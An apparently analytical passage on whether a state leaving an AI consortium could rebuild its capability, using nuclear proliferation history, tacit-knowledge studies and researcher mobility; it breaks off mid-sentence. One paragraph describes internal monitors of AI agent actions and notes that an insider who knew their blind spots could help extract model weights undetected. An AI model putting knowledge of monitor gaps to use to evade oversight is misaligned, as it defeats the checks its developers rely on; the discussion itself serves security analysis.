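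The evidence against a strong link between nuclear energy and weapons programmes comes from power stations. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compares countries with and without power reactors from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a reactor in operation had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.25 percent for the rest. If reactors under construction are also counted, the figures are 0.51 and 0.20 percent, but the higher figure is based on only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years. Once Miller controls for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme are 1.4 times as high for countries with an energy programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

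Miller accepts that reactors can help a weapons programme. But he argues that an energy programme also attracts foreign intelligence and inspectors, and that a state dependent on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. In his view, these political effects roughly cancel out the technical help. If his argument carries over to AI, a consortium member that relied on live access would be better able to build a rival system but would also have more reason not to.

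Miller's and Fuhrmann's results conflict less than they appear to, because the two scholars largely measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors and general know-how, because a state obviously needs some nuclear knowledge to build a bomb.

Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often hold back weapons programmes in developing countries. One possible reason is that scientists who train abroad get the contacts and qualifications to stay there. An AI consortium's smaller members could likewise lose their best engineers to the host country's companies.

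### Did the wish for a bomb come first?

All the positive findings face the same objection. A state that wants nuclear weapons will look harder for nuclear help, so assistance and weapons could be correlated even if the assistance made no difference. The weapons programme often came first. Ten of the countries that Miller lists as pursuing weapons had an energy programme at the time. Five of those ten, including France, South Africa and Taiwan, began building their first power reactor after starting their weapons programme. Pakistan's weapons programme began in January 1972, eleven months before its first power reactor started up and two years before the first sensitive assistance that Kroenig records.

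Kroenig answers with matching. He pairs each observation of a state that had received assistance with the most similar observation of a state that had not, based on wealth, industry, rivalries and his other controls. Before matching, 76 percent of the assisted observations involved a long-running rivalry, compared with 27 percent of the others. After matching, the figures were 77 and 74 percent. In the matched sample, assistance raises the risk by more than 1,200 percent, a larger effect than in the original comparison.

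Matching cannot account for how badly a government wanted the bomb, because nobody has a good measure of it. Two states with the same income and the same kind of enemy can differ in determination. Another of Kroenig's models addresses this more directly by including only the 18 states that had weapons programmes. All of them wanted the bomb to some extent, and assistance still raised the risk of getting it by 338 percent. That is less than half the first estimate, which suggests that demand accounted for part of the larger figure. The remaining effect may still partly reflect suppliers choosing the most capable of the 18.

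*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* uses more than 2,000 civilian agreements from 1950 to 2000 to test why states provide nuclear help. Fuhrmann finds that they do it mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with friendly democracies, which suggests that assistance does not simply follow demand. But strategic reasons can also lead suppliers to help countries that have their own reasons to want a bomb. Kroenig finds that states give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them, and a dangerous enemy is one such reason.

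IAEA assistance is open to the agency's members in general, so suppliers' favouritism should affect it less. But states ask for the projects they want, so recipients' own choices probably affect it more. A state already thinking about weapons would have good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle instead of, say, medical isotopes.

Judging by these studies, help with the most sensitive plants and materials probably makes a state that is determined to build nuclear weapons more likely to succeed. It is much less certain that ordinary civil cooperation makes a state want weapons. By analogy, a consortium should worry more about members that join its training runs than about those whose officials only learn to ask good questions.

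### The slowest step

Returning scientists and borrowed designs mostly helped countries avoid methods that would not work. French chemists did not have to search for a way to isolate plutonium, while Iraq spent ten years on methods that failed. Even without returning scientists to tell them, scientists in every programme after 1945 also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started.

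The countries still had to build the plants that made the material. Suppose this takes *m* months, designing the weapon takes *w* months, and turning the two into a tested device takes another *a* months. If the first two jobs run side by side, the total time *T* is about:

*T = max(m, w) + a*

In Britain, *m* was about 62 months and *a* about 6. Penney's experience at Los Alamos must have shortened *w*, but if it cut the design work from, say, 50 months to 30 (both invented figures), Britain would still have had to wait for plutonium and would have finished no earlier. Experience of running Hanford would have been more useful, but the Americans had not shared it. In China, the enriched uranium arrived about 41 months after the Soviet experts left, and the test came nine months later.

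Dennis calls missing know-how a "show slower", meaning it delays a programme without stopping it. The British case suggests that the delay depends on which know-how is missing. A consortium that wanted to lengthen its members' breakout time would need to identify the slowest step and guard its knowledge of that step most carefully.

Nobody could buy a plutonium plant as an ordinary product, so each country had to spend years building one. A state with money and access to chips could build an AI data centre much faster, in about four months according to Finke's fastest example. Learning how to train the model might then be the slowest step, and people who already knew how would matter more than they did in these nuclear programmes.

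## What the staff of an AI consortium would know

An AI consortium would have researchers who train the advisor, operators who run and secure it, and national officials who ask it questions. All of them would learn things that aren't written in any manual. A former member that wanted to build its own advisor would probably gain most from the researchers, who are also the hardest to replace.

### Training the advisor

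Researchers first prepare the data by choosing the text, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind of text to include. They also choose the training settings, such as how far each step should adjust the weights. After the main training run, other teams teach the model to answer questions, reward it for solving hard problems and make it run faster. The final settings are explicit knowledge and would fit in a short file, but that file would leave out the settings that failed and, usually, the reasons for choosing the ones that worked.

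Failed experiments are valuable because the choices made in training a model affect each other. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, explained this to the journalist Alex Heath in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* in August 2025. One programmer on a word processor can build the save button while another works on cloud storage, but when a team trains a model, everyone's work ends up in the same set of weights. A decision in the main run can upset a later stage in ways that are hard to predict.

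Suppose a training method involves ten choices with three options each. If the choices were independent, a team could test them one at a time in 30 trials. If they all interacted, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to consider. A researcher who remembered one bad option for each choice would cut that to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real teams try only a few combinations, mostly on small models. A former member with the settings file would already have one combination that works, but it might have to search again if its chips, data or model size were different.

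The research organisation Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories, so a former member would need a team with experience in most of the work.

### Running the advisor and questioning it

Operators learn which warnings come before a chip fails and how to restart a training run that has stopped halfway. A former member could hire people with similar skills from cloud companies. Knowledge of the consortium's security would be more sensitive. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by the AI agents on the company's main internal platform, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000, according to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human. If a consortium had similar monitors, an operator who knew what they missed could help a government undetected to ask the model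 forbidden questions or copy its weights.

Some operators might also see what other members ask, and a defence ministry's questions would reveal a good deal about its fears. When intelligence services share secrets, the recipient may not pass them on without permission from the agency that supplied them. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting this rule for AI inspections.

Officials who question the advisor learn how much background to give it, when to split a problem into parts, and which confident answers to check. Some of this knowledge would be useless after departure, because it is specific to a system they could no longer use. The rest might carry over to other models. Luan thinks the leading models are becoming more alike as they train on more data. If so, an official who can question one well should soon be able to question another.

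### How many people can train a leading model

Scher and colleagues collected several estimates to learn whether governments could keep track of AI researchers. The second row of the table comes from Luan's interview.

| Group | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a very large compute budget | Under 150 | His guess in an interview |
| Other extremely valuable contributors | About 500 | The same interview |
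| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, then an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | The entire staff of ten companies, rounded up |

Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by first adding up the people credited on GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168), which gives 2,708. They then nearly doubled this total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count, and for other firms that may also have suitable staff.

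These lists are a poor measure of expertise. Google credited almost six times as many people as DeepSeek, which must partly reflect different habits in giving credit. Someone who cleaned data for a month may count the same as someone who designed the training run. The lists also come from different years, so a researcher who changed employers could appear twice. Scher and colleagues call their figure conservative, which suits their purpose because it is safer to overestimate how many people a government must watch. A state planning to recruit from this group should assume it is smaller than their figure.

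Luan's estimate is much rougher. Heath asked how many people in the world could conceive and train a frontier model from start to finish, and Luan said "probably sub-150", depending on how generous you want to be. He didn't describe any count. He was well placed to guess, as a former research leader at OpenAI and Google, but he may know the Californian laboratories better than the Chinese ones.

He also said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. He thought junior staff improve very quickly if they work with a couple of people who have learned the lessons of earlier training runs. That speed matters more for a former member than the exact total. Six experienced researchers who went home might be enough to train a national team, much as the first nuclear scientists a country sent abroad often trained the next group.

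Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of chips and data. Yet Meta credited more people on Llama 3 than OpenAI did on GPT-5. If their explanation is right, a consortium could learn little about a departing member's expertise from a headcount, and would need to look at what the member's staff had done.

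### What followed when researchers moved

Luan's own career is an example. He led research and engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then led the work on large language models at Google, which produced a strong model called PaLM. He left to co-found Adept, a startup that built AI agents. Adept raised $450 million, but Luan concluded that the remaining research would need computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars. In 2024 he and most of Adept's technical team moved to Amazon.

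In March 2025 Amazon released a preview of Nova Act, a tool for building agents that use a web browser. Luan said some business customers were getting it to work more than 95 percent of the time. But a year after the move, Heath said that Amazon's general model, Nova, was still not in the same class as the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Luan did not dispute it. Bonifield reports in *Amazon AGI Lab Head David Luan Departs to Focus on AI Development* that Luan has since left Amazon after less than two years there.

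An experienced team with a rich employer therefore produced a good product fairly quickly but did not take the company to the frontier in its first year. This is weak evidence, because Luan's group worked mainly on agents and ran separately from the rest of Amazon. But it suggests that a former member should not expect its returning researchers to rebuild the advisor within months, even with money and chips.

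Luan also argued that newcomers catch up most easily when the industry changes its methods, because the leaders' experience with the old method starts to hold them back. He gave the example of DeepSeek, which went straight to models that reason step by step. If a state left just before such a change, its researchers might have learned the wrong lessons. They might also matter less, because everyone would be starting again.

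### Going home as a benefit and as a leak

CERN depends on scientists returning to their home countries. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, list this among six reasons for CERN's success, because every member state gains from what its researchers bring back. CERN's research is open, like Dubna's, so it has few secrets to lose.

A secured AI project would want its researchers to stay. If one goes home with the training methods, as A. Q. Khan did with URENCO's centrifuge designs, the consortium has lost control of those methods even though no member country has withdrawn.

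The national ties that help a consortium recruit researchers could also help a former member get them back. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope a partnership of mid-sized powers could "call home" many of them. But the figure includes anyone who grew up in Canada or France and has worked in California for twenty years. It also relies on citations, and the people who run large training projects may publish little. Still, a researcher who moved for patriotic reasons might move again if their home government left the consortium and asked for help.

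A consortium could let officials come and go freely, along with researchers working on models it meant to publish. It would restrict only the staff working on the most advanced training runs, perhaps a few dozen people, but these would also be the people their governments most wanted back.

### Secondment and secrecy

A researcher on secondment works for the consortium but remains an employee of a home institution, which can usually recall them. If the consortium employs its researchers directly, a departing state can only ask them to return. Direct employment therefore seems safer for the core training team, although members might object to paying for a project that kept their best scientists.

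Short secondments spread knowledge among more people, each of whom knows less. If a state fills 20 research posts on three-year terms, 80 people will have held them after twelve years, compared with 20 on twelve-year terms. With short terms, the consortium would also lose its researchers around the time that, on Luan's estimate, the best of them were reaching the frontier.

Secrecy law carries stronger penalties. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Disclosing it without authorisation can lead to fines or prison. US export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. If a consortium's main laboratory were there, a Dutch researcher might need a licence to read an American colleague's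 notes, unless the treaty or a change in the law provided an exemption.

These laws work best while the researcher is within reach of a government that wants to enforce them. A former member that was building its own advisor would be unlikely to prosecute its citizens for helping. The remaining members could threaten to arrest those citizens if they travelled, but that might do little to deter someone with a secure job at home.

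Secrecy rules also need an exception for people who report wrongdoing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to those who reported them. A consortium would want similar protections, because an engineer might be the first to notice that a member was secretly building a rival system.

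Another recent case shows what a secrecy agreement can protect. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, deep access to its internal data for about eleven weeks in autumn 2026, with the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that it had made these cuts. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that they included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have told a rival which step was slowest. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

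The agreement kept the information out of the report, but METR's staff still know what they read. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. A consortium's inspectors would also learn its methods, so they would need the same secrecy terms as its staff.

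### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet collapse, some of the Western money paid to Russian weapons scientists went through the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up to pay for peaceful research. It opened in Moscow in 1994. Scher and colleagues see it as a model for supporting AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban.

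Nobody knows how many scientists would have left without the money. The best evidence is probably a survey of about 600 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. That is encouraging, but people who win grants may differ from those who do not, and someone who would consider a job may not take it. Russia left the centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

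The centre could compete on pay because its scientists were earning very little, but AI researchers have much better offers. When Luan mentioned Adept's $450 million, Heath joked that it would now pay for one researcher. A consortium might do better to offer a departing state's nationals permanent jobs, and residence for their families, before their government called them home. The former member would call this poaching, with some justification, because it would have paid for part of their training.

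### If the advisor does the research

Anthropic's September 2026 index suggests that AI systems are taking over some of what researchers do. It uses a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, where the AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

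Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A Claude-based agent classified 15,000 tasks from a sample of the work, as TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* explains, so Anthropic was using Claude to assess Claude's own contribution. The company checked whether staff had moved on to new kinds of work that the index missed, and found no increase in such work since January. But the index is still a prototype and covers only one company, and a share of tasks reveals little about which tasks are hardest to replace.

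The remaining human work can still limit the pace. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)*

If *p* is 0.26 and the AI's share takes no time, *S* is only about 1.35, assuming that shares of tasks match shares of time and that the rest of the work goes no faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem at Anthropic, where people reviewing code have become a bottleneck.

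METR's estimate is higher than 1.35. It thinks Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Part of the difference may come from the large share of work in which Claude only collaborates. METR warned that the doubling may apply only to well-specified tasks, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Experienced researchers should be hardest to replace in messier work, such as deciding which problem is worth spending a month on.

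Even that advantage may be shrinking. The summary site gentic.news reports an Anthropic test in which its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic still regarded research judgement as a human strength.

How much a former member could do with its returning researchers would depend largely on which AI systems it could still use. Researchers who had done most of their work through the joint advisor would lose access to it when they left, and might have less skill of their own than their years of service suggested. If their government could buy a good research agent elsewhere, it would need fewer researchers, but it would still want those who knew which experiments had failed.

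Faster progress would also make their knowledge go out of date sooner. If the field moves twice as fast, a year away from the work leaves a researcher about as far behind as two years used to. A consortium could therefore pay departing researchers to spend a year on other work before they joined a national project.

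## Whether written answers are enough to rebuild a capability

Even if a former member got none of its researchers back, it would still have its saved answers, perhaps a million for each year of membership. These would be better than anything human experts had written. How much of a capability it could rebuild from them depends on how much of a skill anyone can put in writing.

Doubts about whether text is enough go back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who wrote in the mid-20th century that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political motive. He feared state planning of science, and argued that no government could plan work that depended so much on personal skill. Historians and sociologists kept the idea because it explained what they saw. In the 1930s, for example, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on their cyclotron, an early particle accelerator,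 but other laboratories often could not build one without a student from Berkeley.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define tacit knowledge, in a passage that Carrigan quotes, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets make a large difference to a consortium, because a superhuman advisor might write down what experts never have, but the saved answers will lack anything that nobody can write down.

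### The laser that nobody built from the journals

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed a group of British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had got it working in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The device was small, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

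Nobody interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and many articles were available by then. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had succeeded, or by exchanging staff with it. One visit was often not enough, and visitors who failed after returning home telephoned with more questions. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

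In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. The wire between a heavy electrical component and the top of the laser had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the component close to the top. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser did not work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show how long a wire should be.

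Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratory that struggled could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

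Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. A consortium could set up its advisor to treat sensitive subjects the same way.

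Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. An advisor that has only read about a process might be no more useful than that go-between. It would do better if members had spent years telling it what happened when they followed its instructions, as the agriculture ministry did with its wheat.

Collins called his case untypical of science as a whole. He had picked a new technique with visible hardware because tacit knowledge would be easy to spot there. He also accepted that somebody might one day succeed from published sources. An American laboratory set out to follow a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know how that attempt had ended.

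Delays can last much longer than a few months. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them, succeeding in the summer of 1999. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### The textbook that a weapons designer could not write

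MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, a much larger technology, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They used the history of the first bomb, the record of how nuclear weapons spread, and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

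The physicists who planned Los Alamos knew the relevant physics and expected the rest to be easy. The first plan, in 1942, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi explained in The Independent that many of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Some of the missing knowledge was ordinary physics that nobody had measured yet, rather than tacit knowledge, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that engineers might have found more of it in their own fields' textbooks.

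The interviews are better evidence. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the results of many earlier tests. They still called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 percent of it, and they relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. One designer tried to put all this judgement into a secret textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Newcomers with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained.

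Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how irreplaceable they were. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who supported a ban also thought judgement was essential. So did some of the computing specialists, who might have liked to argue that their programs were enough. However, the designers mostly worked on very refined weapons, where small errors matter more than in crude ones.

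The record of how weapons spread is harder to interpret. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. Dennis presents the failures as a case of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore was trying a new kind of weapon, so the failures are weak evidence about whether the documents were enough to copy an existing one.

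Every other country that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded at its first attempt, mostly without much help from people who had built one before. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument, but reply that these countries had to reinvent much, even Britain, whose Los Alamos veterans had written a working manual from memory. MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to estimate how long the design work alone would take, because each country also had to make its own nuclear material.

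### Can a country forget how to build something?

If tacit knowledge exists only in people, it can die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped for long enough, say two generations, and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The documents would survive, but a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than simply copy it.

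They give three reasons not to overstate this. Everyone would still know that the weapons were possible. Engineers could bring relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. And a government that wanted only a crude weapon might avoid most of the difficulties that earlier programmes met.

Whether knowledge is tacit can also depend on who is talking to whom. A designer can leave something unsaid with a colleague but has to spell it out for people at a factory. On this view, a country could lose a capability when groups stop dealing with one another, even if each group still remembers its own part.

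The specifications for American nuclear weapons were never complete, and factory workers learned how to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the factory asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. A country that had kept every drawing would still need people who could answer such questions. A consortium's members might come to use the advisor for these questions, and a former member would then have to find people who could answer them.

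Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex. The country would also have to give up materials and institutions, and change what people think the weapons are for. Even then, he thinks a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do it. This fits Dennis's view that missing know-how delays a programme without stopping it, and the same seems true of AI.

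A shorter break in practice can do a different kind of harm by making people overconfident in the tools they still have. The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior designers left. Those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more, and younger staff trusted them most. When testing resumed, one test showed that the programs had badly underestimated how much ageing affected many existing weapons. A former member that could no longer question the advisor might likewise grow more confident in its saved answers as the people who knew the limits of those answers retired.

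### Three physicists and a library

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 the laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. Officials called this the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know how many more countries could get the bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the three worked part-time for three years, starting in the university library, and handed in a design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of Hiroshima's.

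The three beginners' impressive result shows that secrecy alone did not protect the basic design. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear state was getting the nuclear material, not scientific know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees would probably have objected that the three never had to build anything.

The team also had help from experienced bomb designers. When the three physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and passed it to an intermediary, and the designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. This was quite close to live access, because the physicists could put a new question to people who knew more than they did, learn that an idea had failed and try another. A former member reading its saved answers could not do that, and the experiment does not show how far the team would have got with the library alone.

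A design on paper still has to be manufactured. Somebody has to find suppliers, train workers, and decide what to do when a material differs slightly from the one in the drawing. Even a factory that has made the product before may not be able to make it the same way again, because suppliers go out of business and safety rules ban old materials. The expert who praised the Livermore design judged the idea and had no product to test.

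The three physicists had to produce a soundly reasoned design, which experts can judge from a document, whereas the TEA laser laboratories had to build a laser that worked. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that saved answers would help a former member much more with deciding what to build than with building it.

### Novices with a chatbot

The studies so far are about articles and drawings. Unlike these, AI models can answer questions, so they might pass on more of what experts leave out. By early 2026, the best models were beating experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work in biology.

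Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped novices in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 participants into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. The study is much stronger evidence than earlier hands-on studies, which often had ten people or fewer, because it was larger, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

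Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five. The difference could easily be due to chance, and because almost everybody failed, the trial provided little evidence about who would finish.

Success at single tasks is more informative. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the trial doesn't prove one.

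The result still counts against the expectation that good answers turn directly into working skill. The novices could ask the model about each mistake as they made it, yet it helped them little. They may not have known what to ask or how to apply the replies, and written tests do not measure these skills. A former member's professional staff would be better at both. They would also have answers from a far better system, but they could not ask it about new mistakes.

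Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the result does not establish a lasting limit on what AI can teach.

### What a superhuman advisor could put in writing

No experiment has tested anything like the joint advisor, so what follows is inference. A former member's best hope is that much tacit knowledge is tacit only because experts did not notice it. The laser builders never wrote down the length of the wire because they did not know it mattered. A very good advisor might work it out from the physics, or notice that every failed laser its members reported had a long wire. It could then add one sentence to the instructions and save the next laboratory months.

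It could also correct the opposite mistake by saying that a banister rail will do. This might be even more useful, since a state working alone has no one else to tell it which difficulties it can ignore.

Some skills would remain hard to write down. For one step in American weapons production, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as a worker's eye. An advisor could describe what the worker sees, and perhaps supply pictures, but a new worker would still need practice. The advisor also could not list everything that might matter. One source MacKenzie and Spinardi quote says that specifying every material and process would be "an infinite task".

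An advisor with live access does not need to finish that task, because it can wait until something goes wrong, ask what the equipment looks like and deal with that one fault. A member that leaves loses this help and keeps only the record of faults that have already happened. That record would be useful, because many faults recur. But a project that is new to the former member will produce new faults, and an engineering team might take months to identify one that the advisor could have identified in an afternoon.

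The advisor could also tutor staff, which may be the best way for a member to prepare for leaving. An engineer whose work the advisor has criticised for three years keeps what she has learned. The evidence on teaching practical skills this way is mixed. The laser scientists got useful help by telephone, but usually after they had visited. Collins thinks that science depends on small groups who meet face to face, and that remote contact works reasonably well only between people who already know each other.

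Collins had made a broader claim in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. According to Taber's review, he thinks an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, not to individuals, and that machines cannot share it. His view of machines looks weaker now that AI models have learned from an enormous amount of what societies write, but he may still be right that the knowledge belongs to society. If so, a few well-tutored engineers would achieve much less in a country with no industry around them, which is roughly what happened in Libya.

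A member that expected to leave could also ask the advisor for a manual to use afterwards. It could describe its factories, staff and suppliers in detail and ask what was likely to go wrong at each stage, how to recognise it and what to do. No human expert could write such a manual well, but a superhuman advisor might. The manual would be much better than a million answers to separate questions, most of which would assume that the reader could ask again. But the request would be easy to spot, because few members would have an innocent reason to make it.

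### Which saved answers last

Some saved answers would lose their value faster than others. The rate seems to depend mostly on whether the former member can check an answer without the advisor, and on how much the answer relies on circumstances that will change. The ranking in the table, which lists the most durable type first, is inferred from these two factors.

| Type of answer | How a former member could check it | What reduces its value |
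|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Go through each step, by hand or by computer | Almost nothing |
| Software | Run it and test it | New chips, other programs and security flaws |
| Designs | Build and test a prototype | Missing parts, suppliers or factory skills |
| Process instructions | Follow them on its own equipment | Differences in materials, machines and staff |
| Advice tied to a date | Wait and see | Time |

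A mathematical proof is the safest thing to keep. If a computer can check every step, nobody has to trust the advisor or understand how it found the argument. The proof will also still be correct fifty years after the country leaves. Most ministries would have few uses for proofs, though, so losing this part of the archive might matter least, even though it might last the longest.

Software comes next because it can be copied exactly. A programmer can run the same file, whereas a laser builder had to recreate an object from a description. The former member would still need people who could repair the software. If the advisor had written a very large program that no human fully understood, the first serious fault could be hard to fix.

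AI models are trained with software, so the lessons from lasers and bombs probably exaggerate how hard it would be to copy a training method. A state rebuilding the advisor with the code, the data and similar chips would start from code that already runs, and would need the advisor and its former researchers mainly when it had to change the setup.

Designs are less certain to be enough, because a former member also needs the industry to build from them. One with strong industry could do a lot with a good turbine design, but one without it could not build the turbine. Even so, a tested design should narrow the search, because engineers would know what they were aiming for and could recognise when they had achieved it.

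Process instructions are riskier, since every step has to work. Suppose a procedure has *n* steps, and the written instructions for each are good enough with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole procedure works at the first attempt is

*P = pⁿ*

If a procedure has 40 steps and each has a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 30 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require each step to be right about 99.7 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real faults are often related, but the example suggests why very good instructions can still fail. A failed run does not always reveal which step was wrong. With live access, the member could describe the failure and ask.

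A member can retain the ability to carry out a process for longer by building the required skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. A state that used the advisor's instructions to build equipment while it was a member would keep more of its capability than one that only stored them, provided it could also maintain the equipment.

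Advice tied to a date loses its value fastest. A forecast of next spring's wheat disease is nearly useless two years later, and so is advice on what a rival government will accept in this month's negotiations. Officials might still learn something from how the advisor weighed the evidence. They would have to be careful, because an old answer can be worded as confidently as a new one, and the advisor would no longer be there to tell them the situation had changed.

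## Saved answers as training data for a national model

A former member could also train an AI model on its saved answers, instead of leaving its engineers to read them. It would start with an existing model, perhaps one whose weights anyone can download, and use distillation to teach it to answer as the advisor did. Ministries could then ask this student model questions they hadn't put to the advisor before the withdrawal. The student's quality would probably depend more on which topics the saved answers left out than on how many answers there were.

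### How a student learns from a teacher

At each step of an answer, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To train a student on saved text, a program shows it a question *x* and the teacher's answer, made up of the tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, and calculates a loss:

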